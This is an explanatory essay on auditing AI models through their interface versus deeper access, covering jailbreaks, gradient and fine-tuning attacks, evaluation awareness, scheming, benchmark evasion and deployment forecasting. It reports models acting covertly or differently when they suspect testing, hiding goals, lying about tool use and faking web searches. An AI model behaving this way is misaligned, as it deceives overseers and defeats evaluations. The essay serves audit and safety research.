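# Can an AI model be certified secure by testing it only through its interface?

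## What auditors can see, and what certifying a model would mean

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria, and an external audit is one carried out by someone other than the developer. External auditors of chatbots mostly put questions or scenarios to the system and study its replies. Demand for their work is growing. On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outside researchers often have access only to the interface, while a developer's own staff may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Whether an auditor with only interface access can vouch for a model's security depends on what each kind of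 access allows and on what the auditor claims by calling a model "secure".

### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The model writes a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and running the computation again. The computation depends on a very large set of numbers, the *weights*. In pre-training, developers run the model on huge amounts of internet text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. To decide how to adjust them, they compute a *gradient*, which measures, for each weight, how much the prediction error would change if that weight increased slightly. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes while turning an input into an output. They differ from input to input,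 whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again.

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, a recipe for poison included. Developers therefore add preference-based training, which moves the model towards outputs that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, give as their example the pipeline behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. After some fine-tuning on ideal answers, it runs in three steps:

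1. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the preference model (or reward model), to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the surer its prediction that people would choose the higher one.
3. The main model answers a large set of prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

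If the people in the first step prefer a refusal over a poison recipe, the main model learns to refuse such requests. The training raises the average score on the prompts the developers collected, but no step checks every prompt a stranger might write.

### Red-teaming

Developers and auditors look for the gaps by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. People can do it by hand, with role-play, false pretexts, rare languages or a request spread over several messages. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which the attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would refuse if the word were typed normally.

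Programs can red-team too. A typical one proposes inputs, scores the replies, keeps the most promising inputs, varies them and repeats the process. Testers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of targeted harmful behaviours) on which the attack works. People and programs tend to find different attacks. Human attackers write readable sentences, while programs that use gradients often find strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try. Which programs an auditor can run depends on how much of the model she can access.

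### Five levels of access

Suppose a regulator asks an auditor whether a chatbot will give users working instructions for making a nerve agent. The levels of access below follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which also tabulates the techniques each level permits.

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. She can ask for the instructions outright, put the request inside a story, or run programs that search for a successful attack using only the replies. She can also build an attack on a freely downloadable model, whose weights she has, and test whether it works on the chatbot. Even if every transcript shows a refusal, she cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped the message before it reached the model.

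*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of output tokens. Suppose the chatbot refuses two phrasings of the request, but the probability that it would open with "Sure" was 0.0001 after the first and 0.05 after the second. The two refusals look the same through the interface, but an auditor who has the probabilities can see that the second phrasing came closer to getting an answer, and can keep refining it.

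*De facto white-box access* lets her run any analysis on the model's internals, but she cannot copy the weights, which stay on the developer's machines. She can now use gradients to work out which wording changes would make a compliant answer more likely. She can examine the activations for signs of how the model represents the request, or alter them and see how the model replies. She can also fine-tune the model on a few examples of compliance with other harmful requests. If it then writes correct instructions for the nerve agent, the safety training had only suppressed knowledge that was already in the weights. Tests that change weights or activations rather than inputs are called *model tampering*.

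*White-box access* is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune. In Casper and colleagues' table, it differs from de facto white-box access only in letting the auditor copy the weights. This gives the auditor no new kind of test for the nerve-agent question, and it increases the developer's risk of a leak.

*Outside-the-box access* covers information about how people built and used the system: code, training data, logs, documents, and results of internal tests. The auditor could check whether the training data contained synthesis routes for nerve agents, or read the list of dangerous requests that the developers used in safety training and test the model on kinds of requests they left out. This access complements the other levels rather than ranking above or below them, and it can't replace any of them because documents alone don't let the auditor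 query the model.

Other writers define the access levels differently, and they differ most on fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means having logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights. Two audits labelled grey-box may therefore have almost no techniques in common, so a reader has to check what each auditor was able to do.

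Vassilev and colleagues also use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for how much an *attacker* knows about the system, which is separate from how much access an auditor has. An auditor with access to the weights can study a model that the public will reach only through a chat window. Another auditor may have to judge, through a chat window alone, a model whose weights somebody later steals.

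### Three claims that people run together

The auditor has sent 10,000 requests for the nerve agent through the interface, and the chatbot has refused them all. What may she write?

An auditor may write "we found no failure", because that statement describes her test and stays true whatever the model does with requests she did not send.

"Failures are rare in ordinary use" goes further, because it describes a whole population of requests. To infer it from 10,000 refusals, she must assume that her requests resemble those of real users and that the model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results mean much outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models may behave differently when they can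 tell they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Even if failures are rare, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a model that answers safely throughout a small trial may still give away dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If one request in a million leads to a failure, 10,000 tests drawn from the same population have about a 99% chance of revealing no failures, while a billion requests will produce about a thousand.

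The strongest claim an auditor could make, and the only one that is a security property, is that no attacker of a given kind can cause a failure. It covers every input such an attacker could construct, including those nobody has thought of yet.

A little notation makes the gap exact. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same input can bring a refusal on one occasion and a recipe on the next. Write p(x) for the probability that input x leads to a harmful reply; Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability. Then:

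- the claim of rarity is an *average-case* claim: the average of p(x), over inputs x drawn from ordinary use, lies below some small number;
- the claim of security is a *worst-case* claim: the largest value of p(x), over all inputs x within the attacker's reach, lies below some small number.

The average can be tiny while the maximum is 1. If a phrase always unlocks the recipe and turns up by chance in one request in a million, the average may be as low as one in a million, but an attacker who knows the phrase succeeds every time. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, use the same figure to explain why security specialists reason from the worst case, and why one working attack can be enough to discredit a defence. A *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is designed to work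 this way. The more often an attacker can try, the smaller the maximum must be. If p(x) is 0.01, sending the same input a hundred times gives about a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful reply.

In the training described above, developers minimise a model's expected, or average, error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this objective as the reason models still produce very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. Jailbreaks can then make these outputs far more common. Safety training works the same way. Qi and colleagues describe how developers collect prohibited requests and fine-tune the model to make harmful replies to them less likely, which reduces the risk on a fixed collection of examples.

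### Safety, security and certification

The difference between average and worst case is similar to an older distinction between safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. They illustrate the distinction with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but someone who alters the message on purpose can recompute the checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, preference-based training can greatly reduce accidental harm and still fail against a jailbreak, so evidence of one does not refute the other. Many documents on "AI safety" also include deliberate misuse, but from here on "security" means resistance to deliberate attack.

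On this understanding, a jailbreak is a security failure even when it leads to little harm. Critics have objected that the bomb-making advice jailbroken chatbots gave was naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a property of the system in its own right, and that breaking it matters because the same guardrail will have to block more dangerous outputs in later models.

To *certify* a model is to give a justified assurance that a stated property holds against a stated class of attackers or conditions. "This chatbot is secure" certifies nothing, because it leaves out both the property and the attacker. "Nobody with an ordinary account and a week to spend can get working instructions for a nerve agent" has the right form. Separate certificates would be needed for attackers who can fine-tune the model, attackers who have stolen its weights, and attackers who mount an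 *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Justifying such an assurance is hard. Some methods, including formal verification, aim at mathematical proof. Avionics and cryptography rely on formal verification where regulations demand it, but Vassilev and colleagues judge that proof-based methods still need research before they scale to today's large models. In practice, most of the evidence comes from tests.

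### Where the positions part

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) find three views in earlier work on access: that black-box access is a necessary minimum, that it is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and that the access an auditor needs depends on what she is investigating. The dispute over security is slightly different, because some people doubt that testing can certify anything at any level of access.

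Some argue that auditors need white-box and outside-the-box access because tests through the interface miss failures that deeper access would expose. Others argue that the interface can be enough if auditors have enough queries, use a sound method and claim no more than the evidence supports. A third view is that no amount of red-teaming, with or without the weights, can certify a model as secure, because another attack could still succeed where the tested ones failed.

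Someone can hold both the first and third views, asking for the weights while expecting no certificate to result. The parties disagree about four narrower questions. One is what a finite number of queries can prove, and under which assumptions. Another, which is empirical, is whether auditors with deeper access find more, and whether what they find is relevant to the attackers a deployed model will face. The parties also interpret the red-teaming record of preference-trained models differently, because a falling attack success rate may mean that a model has become hard to attack or only that the testers' attacks are outdated. Finally, they disagree about whether developers can give outsiders access to a model's internals without putting the weights, trade secrets or users' data at risk.

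## The case that testing through the interface is not enough

When Casper and colleagues published their argument in June 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, worked only through the interface, with at most some summary documents from the developer. Casper and colleagues feared that regulators would make this practice a standard, and industry was already lobbying for that. In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They also think a poor audit can do harm, because regulators and the public may trust a system that nobody has examined closely.

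### Five complaints about black-box testing

Casper and colleagues first point to the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible twenty-token messages, and an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of them. She has to guess which ones matter, and ordinary test sets leave out jailbreaks and backdoor triggers. Casper and colleagues add that, in general, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

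An auditor who has access only to the interface also can't test the system's parts separately. If a separate filter blocked all 10,000 of her nerve-agent requests, the refusals don't show what the model would do with a request that got through. An attacker who writes in a cipher the filter can't read may find that the model complies. With the filter switched off, the auditor could test the model alone and learn whether it would also refuse.

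A tester's findings also depend on the inputs she chooses. A hiring system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased. Casper and colleagues also cite research on how prompt-based tests led people to misunderstand the "emergent" abilities of language models, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place.

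The complaint about explanations matters more for fairness than for security. Some laws entitle people to an explanation when an automated decision harms them. An auditor without access to a model's internals can change one feature of a loan application at a time and see whether the decision changes, but such methods often fail to identify the real cause. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because the reasons it gives tend not to match the process that produced the answer. If a chatbot says it refused a request because the request was dangerous, the auditor has learned little about whether it will refuse the next dangerous request.

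Finally, black-box findings give developers little guidance on how to fix a model. Their main option after a successful jailbreak is to train the model on it, which may block that one prompt without fixing the weakness it exploited. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Certification suffers too, because once a developer has trained a model on the inputs it failed, a clean result on those same inputs is very weak evidence that the model is secure.

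### What deeper access should add

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box tests are better at finding problems, even in a system that the public will reach only through an interface. Their evidence for this varied a good deal between techniques.

The case that interface testing is not enough was strongest for attacks that use gradients, especially against image classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants to alter a picture slightly so that the system misreads it. If she has the weights, one backward computation gives her the gradient, which shows whether lightening or darkening each pixel brings the error closer. If she has only an interface that returns a score, she can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and querying the system after each change, which takes about 10,000 queries for a picture of 10,000 pixels. Many black-box attacks similarly use repeated queries to estimate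 what a white-box attack computes directly.

Text is harder to attack with gradients because it is made of whole tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Programs therefore use the gradient to shortlist promising token swaps, then try them and keep the best. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading chatbots of 2023, came from running a white-box method on a freely downloadable model and then sending the resulting strings to the chatbots. This is evidence that gradients are useful for finding attacks, but it also shows that an auditor can sometimes benefit from them without having the weights of the model she is testing.

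Attacks on internal representations go a step further. Instead of looking for an input that causes a failure, the auditor alters the activations directly and looks for a pattern of activations that does. Casper and colleagues describe this as relaxing the problem, and the earlier notation shows why it could support a stronger assurance. Write a(x) for the activations that input x produces at some layer, and g(a) for the probability of a harmful reply given activations a, so that p(x) = g(a(x)). Let X be the inputs within the attacker's reach and A a set of activations that includes everything those inputs can produce. Then:

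max of g(a(x)) over x in X ≤ max of g(a) over a in A

If the worst activations in A are harmless, every input in X must be harmless too. Activations also vary smoothly, so the auditor can follow gradients, which she could not do with text. But a search of A can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that the maximum is small. A failure in A may also be a false alarm, since there may be no input that produces those activations. The studies that Casper and colleagues cite as evidence of a link between the two kinds of robustness dealt with vision models.

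### Evidence of absence, and the sycophancy example

Black-box tests can show that a failure exists by producing it. Casper and colleagues argue that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can also provide evidence that a failure does not exist. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives different answers to conservatives and liberals.

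An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats users differently because of their politics can test this through the interface by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in the politics the user mentions, then comparing the replies. If a hundred pairs show no difference, she still doesn't know how the model will behave on topics she hasn't tested. With access to the model's activations, she can train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the user's politics from the activations alone. If no classifier can do this, she has reason to expect that the replies won't differ on untested topics either, because a model cannot adjust its answers to information that its activations do not contain.

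The logic is sound, but the favourable result would be hard to get. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere in its activations, if only because it may be useful later in the conversation. The probe would then succeed even if the model doesn't pander, since a model can represent a fact without letting it affect the answer. To test for pandering, she would have to alter that part of the activations and see whether the replies change. A probe may also fail because it is too simple or reads the wrong layer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody could yet explain in detail how a state-of-the-art model works. The thorough explanations they cite cover networks doing simple tasks.

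### Dormant abilities and the developer's records

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has suppressed. How much this matters depends on what access attackers have. If the developer publishes the weights, loses them to a thief or sells fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5, attackers can fine-tune the model just as an auditor would. If users can only send messages, fine-tuning shows that the model has dangerous abilities, but not whether any message will bring them out.

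Outside-the-box access can help an auditor see what the company left untested and compare the model before and after a safety fix to measure what changed. It can also expose risks in the training data that are hard to trace from a model's replies. For example, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

Advice from the developer's engineers can also be useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, audited one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic later wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Getting a model to perform near the limit of its abilities is difficult, and most of the people who know how to do it work at AI companies.

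### What the 2024 paper concludes

Casper and colleagues conclude that audits should disclose what access the auditors had and which methods they used, because readers cannot interpret an audit properly without knowing both. They also conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, so anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access.

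They do not conclude that a white-box audit can certify a model as secure. The closest they come is calling these deeper kinds of access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor". They list several things that can still spoil an audit, including a lack of money, immature tools, a scope that leaves out important risks, and auditors who go easy on a company because they want its business again. Their argument also doesn't justify the word "necessary", because showing that deeper access permits more scrutiny doesn't show that every rigorous audit needs it, whatever the audit is meant to establish.

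The paper is a survey and reports no new experiments. Its evidence on gradients comes largely from image classifiers, and the jailbreaks it cites date from 2023. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that attacks written by people are among the most effective. It falls back on the argument that the methods complement each other because they find different kinds of attack. Experiments that compare levels of access on the same model could show whether white-box tests still find more attacks in current models.

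### When the developer knows the test

Besides the size of the search, the auditor may have to deal with a developer who wants to pass the audit. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in audits for discrimination, where it is called *fairwashing*.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) examined how a company could use an unfair model to make decisions and explain them with a second, fairer-looking model that mostly agrees with the first (*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*). They found that an explanation built to satisfy one group of complainants could also justify later decisions about other people, and that the deception carried over to other black-box models. They expect this deception to be hard to detect. A company can also manipulate the sample of cases the auditor examines. Fairness scores depend on that sample, so a carefully chosen one can make a biased system look fair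 while still resembling the real data (*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, 2025).

Other work uses "fairwashing" for a model that behaves fairly only during audits. Choosing queries more cleverly doesn't solve this problem, according to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), because most methods for choosing them assume that the system answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. The paper proposes using a second source of data that the audited company does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) still describes designing audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem.

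A provider can easily swap the language model behind an interface. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers who advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one. In what they call benchmark evasion, the provider's software compares each incoming prompt with known test prompts, sends the matches to the advertised model, and sends everything else to the substitute. A developer facing a security audit could similarly send prompts that look like tests through a stricter filter or to a more cautious version of the model. The auditor would then record thousands of refusals without testing the system that customers use.

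A provider who can't recognise the test can mix the two models at random. If a share *s* of replies comes from the substitute, the tester sees the distribution

P(observed) = (1 − s) · P(advertised) + s · P(substitute)

and as *s* shrinks she needs more and more samples to notice. Cai and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of a Llama 3 model, which behaves much like the original. With 20 per cent of replies coming from the compressed version, a statistical test on the text raised the alarm about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it would do so if there were no substitution at all.

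Detection has improved since. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) described a test that also needs only the text of the replies and that caught 10 per cent substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The test calculates how unlikely each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, so the tester needs that model's probabilities as a reference. Someone who buys access to an openly available model can get those probabilities, but an outside auditor of a secret model usually can't.

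Some resellers appear to provide a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that had used one of 17 unofficial services claiming to resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They checked 24 of the models offered by three of these services, and 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its style of reply. The test is probabilistic, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the sellers meant to deceive. But harmfulness scores on these services ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a red-teamer who bought access there could have published an attack success rate for the wrong model.

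The best-documented case involving a major AI developer is Meta's. LMArena is a website that ranks chatbots by having users vote for the better of two replies. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, LMArena had ranked a different version, which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. In Meta's defence, the rules did not forbid customised versions and the model's name included the word "Experimental", according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the release. Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that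 the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LMArena's ranking measures popularity and has little to do with security, but its voters had the same access as a black-box auditor, and they rated a model other than the one Meta released.

Auditors can guard against manipulation by hiding their prompts from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as saying that, in a 2026 pilot, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But secrecy rules out some of the expert help that Anthropic said METR could have used, and it doesn't prove that the tested model is the one on sale. Access to the weights doesn't prove that either if the developer chooses which weights to show. Cai and colleagues favour secure hardware that can attest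 which model produced a reply, although the auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The risk of manipulation is therefore a better argument for checking what the developer has deployed than for giving auditors access to gradients or activations.

### The argument in 2026

Three of the 2024 paper's co-authors were from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. By 2026 the company's main worry was that the model itself might detect that it was being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing organisation AVERI, deals with loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. A model that can deceive and recognise a test may behave well for the auditor and differently afterwards.

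Apollo Research's best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before it answers. When the researchers removed passages of this reasoning about the possibility that o3 was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An auditor with ordinary interface access could not have run either comparison, because she cannot edit the model's reasoning.

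Reading the chain of thought may not be enough. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model voiced this awareness at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the related activations in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research therefore asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, and the model's activations. If a developer can reduce a model's awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. They should also have any other access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show it is unnecessary.

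The o3 result is good evidence that black-box tests can understate how often a model misbehaves. It doesn't justify Apollo Research's broader advice that evaluators should assume test awareness is always present and always affects the results, since the size of the effect is known for very few models. The result also concerns what a model does on its own, while a security audit measures what an attacker can make it do. Test awareness would distort an audit only if models also resist attacks harder when they suspect they are being tested.

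Apollo Research went further in July with *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), which argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. A scheming model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and its reasoning was too obscure for people to follow. Even full access to the final weights might not expose such a model, because later training may have hidden signs that were visible earlier. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run itself.

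It proposes three kinds of assessment. Evaluators could test *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, for a tendency that appears and later vanishes. They could inspect the training data and the tasks the model practised on to see whether training rewarded scheming. They could also review the developer's decisions. Suppose engineers notice alarming passages in the chain of thought and respond by training on nicer-looking examples. Each fix may be reasonable, but after enough of them the model may have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning, and evaluators can no longer take that reasoning at face value.

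Apollo Research intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. It thinks scheming is likely to be easier to detect during training than afterwards, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also says it is unsure how to test for a schemer correctly, even with perfect access, because nobody has yet seen one emerge outside experiments.

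## The case that testing through the interface can be enough

Apollo Research wants auditors to examine how a model was trained. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask instead how little access an auditor can manage with. They conclude that every auditor needs black-box access and that some need more. They set out in detail what an auditor can do through the interface, and for at least one kind of audit they see no clear need for anything else.

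### The least an audit needs

Cen and Alur compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) and the trained model. The first three give only indirect evidence of how the system behaves. The same data can produce many models, depending on the architecture, the settings and the random starting weights, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. An auditor who sees that one group of people hardly appears in the training data can't tell from this how the finished model treats that group. She has to examine the trained model to find out, and black-box access is the weakest form of access to it. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, while an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component.

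Black-box access has practical advantages too. The auditor can test the system before release and try situations that haven't come up yet. Her test doesn't depend on the architecture, so she can use it on several companies' models and repeat it after a developer changes the design. The developer hands over no weights, code or personal data. Software is also much easier to test this way than people. To audit a firm's human recruiters, she would have to gather them all, hand them applications and trust them to decide as they normally would.

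Much of this also applies to an auditor who has the weights, since she could run the same queries herself. The comparison with data, procedure and skeleton shows that she needs the trained model, but it gives no reason to prefer the interface to the weights. The reasons to prefer the interface are that it costs less, exposes fewer secrets and makes audits easier to standardise. Cen and Alur also go too far when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, because a provider can serve the auditor a different model from the one its customers get. Their own paper lists protection against manipulation among the problems it leaves unsolved.

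They acknowledge that an auditor can't learn from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and courts often care about both. One of their examples is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists didn't find until 2019 that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify it much earlier.

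### What Google told the European Union

Google told the EU in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than reading source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, according to a footnote in Casper and colleagues. This is reasonable if read narrowly. Whether a chatbot gives out poison recipes depends mostly on its weights, so an auditor would learn very little about that from the code that runs it, and more by asking the chatbot for a recipe. But "always" is too strong, since a filter's code might show at once that it checks only messages in English. Google was also comparing testing with reading code, while the dispute over white-box access is about weights, activations and gradients. Its statement does not show that an auditor who can test a model gains nothing from having those as well.

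Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* gives two reasons for keeping source code private: it may offer little insight into why a system made a decision, and it could help people abuse the system. The document recommends that audits before release focus on a company's governance, such as whether it has set clear goals for the system and can deal with problems quickly. It doesn't propose extensive outside testing as an alternative to sharing the code, and an auditor could complete the governance audit without giving the system any input.

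Other companies and trade bodies objected to the source-code rule. ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021) called it "not proportional" as drafted, and DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package AI* (2025) still asked the EU to remove it. The companies behind these objections would have to hand over their code, and the objections don't show which audits find the most problems.

### Rules about rates and rules about the worst case

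Interface testing is at its best when the auditor has to measure a rate. Cen and Alur show why by treating an audit as a statistical test. Write f for the system and g(f) for a number that measures how far it breaks a rule, so that the system complies when g(f) is zero or less. If the rule says that a hiring tool must select two groups of applicants at rates no more than η apart, then

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

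If the rule says that no input in some set S may lead to more than η of harm, then

g(f) = max of harm(x) over x in S − η

The hiring rule depends on averages, which an auditor can estimate from a sample. The rule about harm depends on the maximum of p(x) over S, and a sample may miss the input where that maximum occurs. A claim of security has the same form, with p(x) as the harm from input x and S as the set of all inputs the attacker could send.

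Sampling can work well for measuring averages, as audits under New York City's Local Law 144 show. Since 2023 the law has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor has to calculate, among other things, how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. Suppose it selects 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women in a sample of 2,000 each. The standard error of that gap is about 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of six points is very unlikely to be due to chance, and seeing the weights would not change the result. Cen and Alur find it unclear whether an auditor who knows what mix of applicants to test needs more than black-box access, because the law concerns outcomes, which the auditor measures as rates.

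The same framework shows that a security test that finds no failures proves little. A statistical test starts from a presumption, which evidence can reject but cannot confirm. If the auditor presumes that a chatbot is secure, 10,000 refusals do not confirm that it is. To certify the chatbot, she would have to presume that it is insecure and collect enough evidence to reject that presumption.

The auditor's choice of presumption also affects how much the developer will show her. If she presumes that an employer is compliant, the employer does best to hand over as little data as possible. Cen and Alur think New York's law, which doesn't settle the presumption, may encourage this. A developer who must overturn a presumption of insecurity has a reason to offer more than an interface.

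Cen and Alur regard auditing as a statistical exercise once a regulator has fixed the rule, the presumption, the acceptable error rate and the assumptions about how the system produces its outputs. They leave open when an auditor needs more access than queries provide. They suggest that audits of privacy, or of whether a model has "unlearned" some data, may need it, but they don't work out the answer for security.

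### Forecasting a release from old conversations

To estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary use, an auditor needs a realistic sample of what people will ask it. Test prompts are usually a poor sample, because people write or select them to be difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took their sample from OpenAI users' past conversations.

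Suppose somebody sent an older model six messages about a tax form and got a reply to each. The researchers pick one of the six messages at random, say the fourth, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. They do this for a large random sample of conversations, search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have another model grade each reply for the kinds they already know. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, they run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

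Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who connect their own software to the models. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content or unhealthy conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as making up the result of a web search.

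The forecasts for GPT-5.4, made from conversations with GPT-5.2, ranged from very good to very bad. These are some from each end, in incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
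| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast that this behaviour would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, so their forecast was about 21 times too low. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software that replayed the conversations and the software that runs ChatGPT. They calculate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

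Over three releases, most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The method was best at predicting the direction of larger changes. Among harmful-content categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. On GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that a much simpler method, assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2, did about as well. Their simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

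The published GPT-5.4 figures also come from forecasts registered after the model's release. The team had registered a first set before the launch, but it then improved its software and registered a second set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected the comparison methods used in the published figures. The results for earlier models are retrospective, as is the finding that an audit of simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

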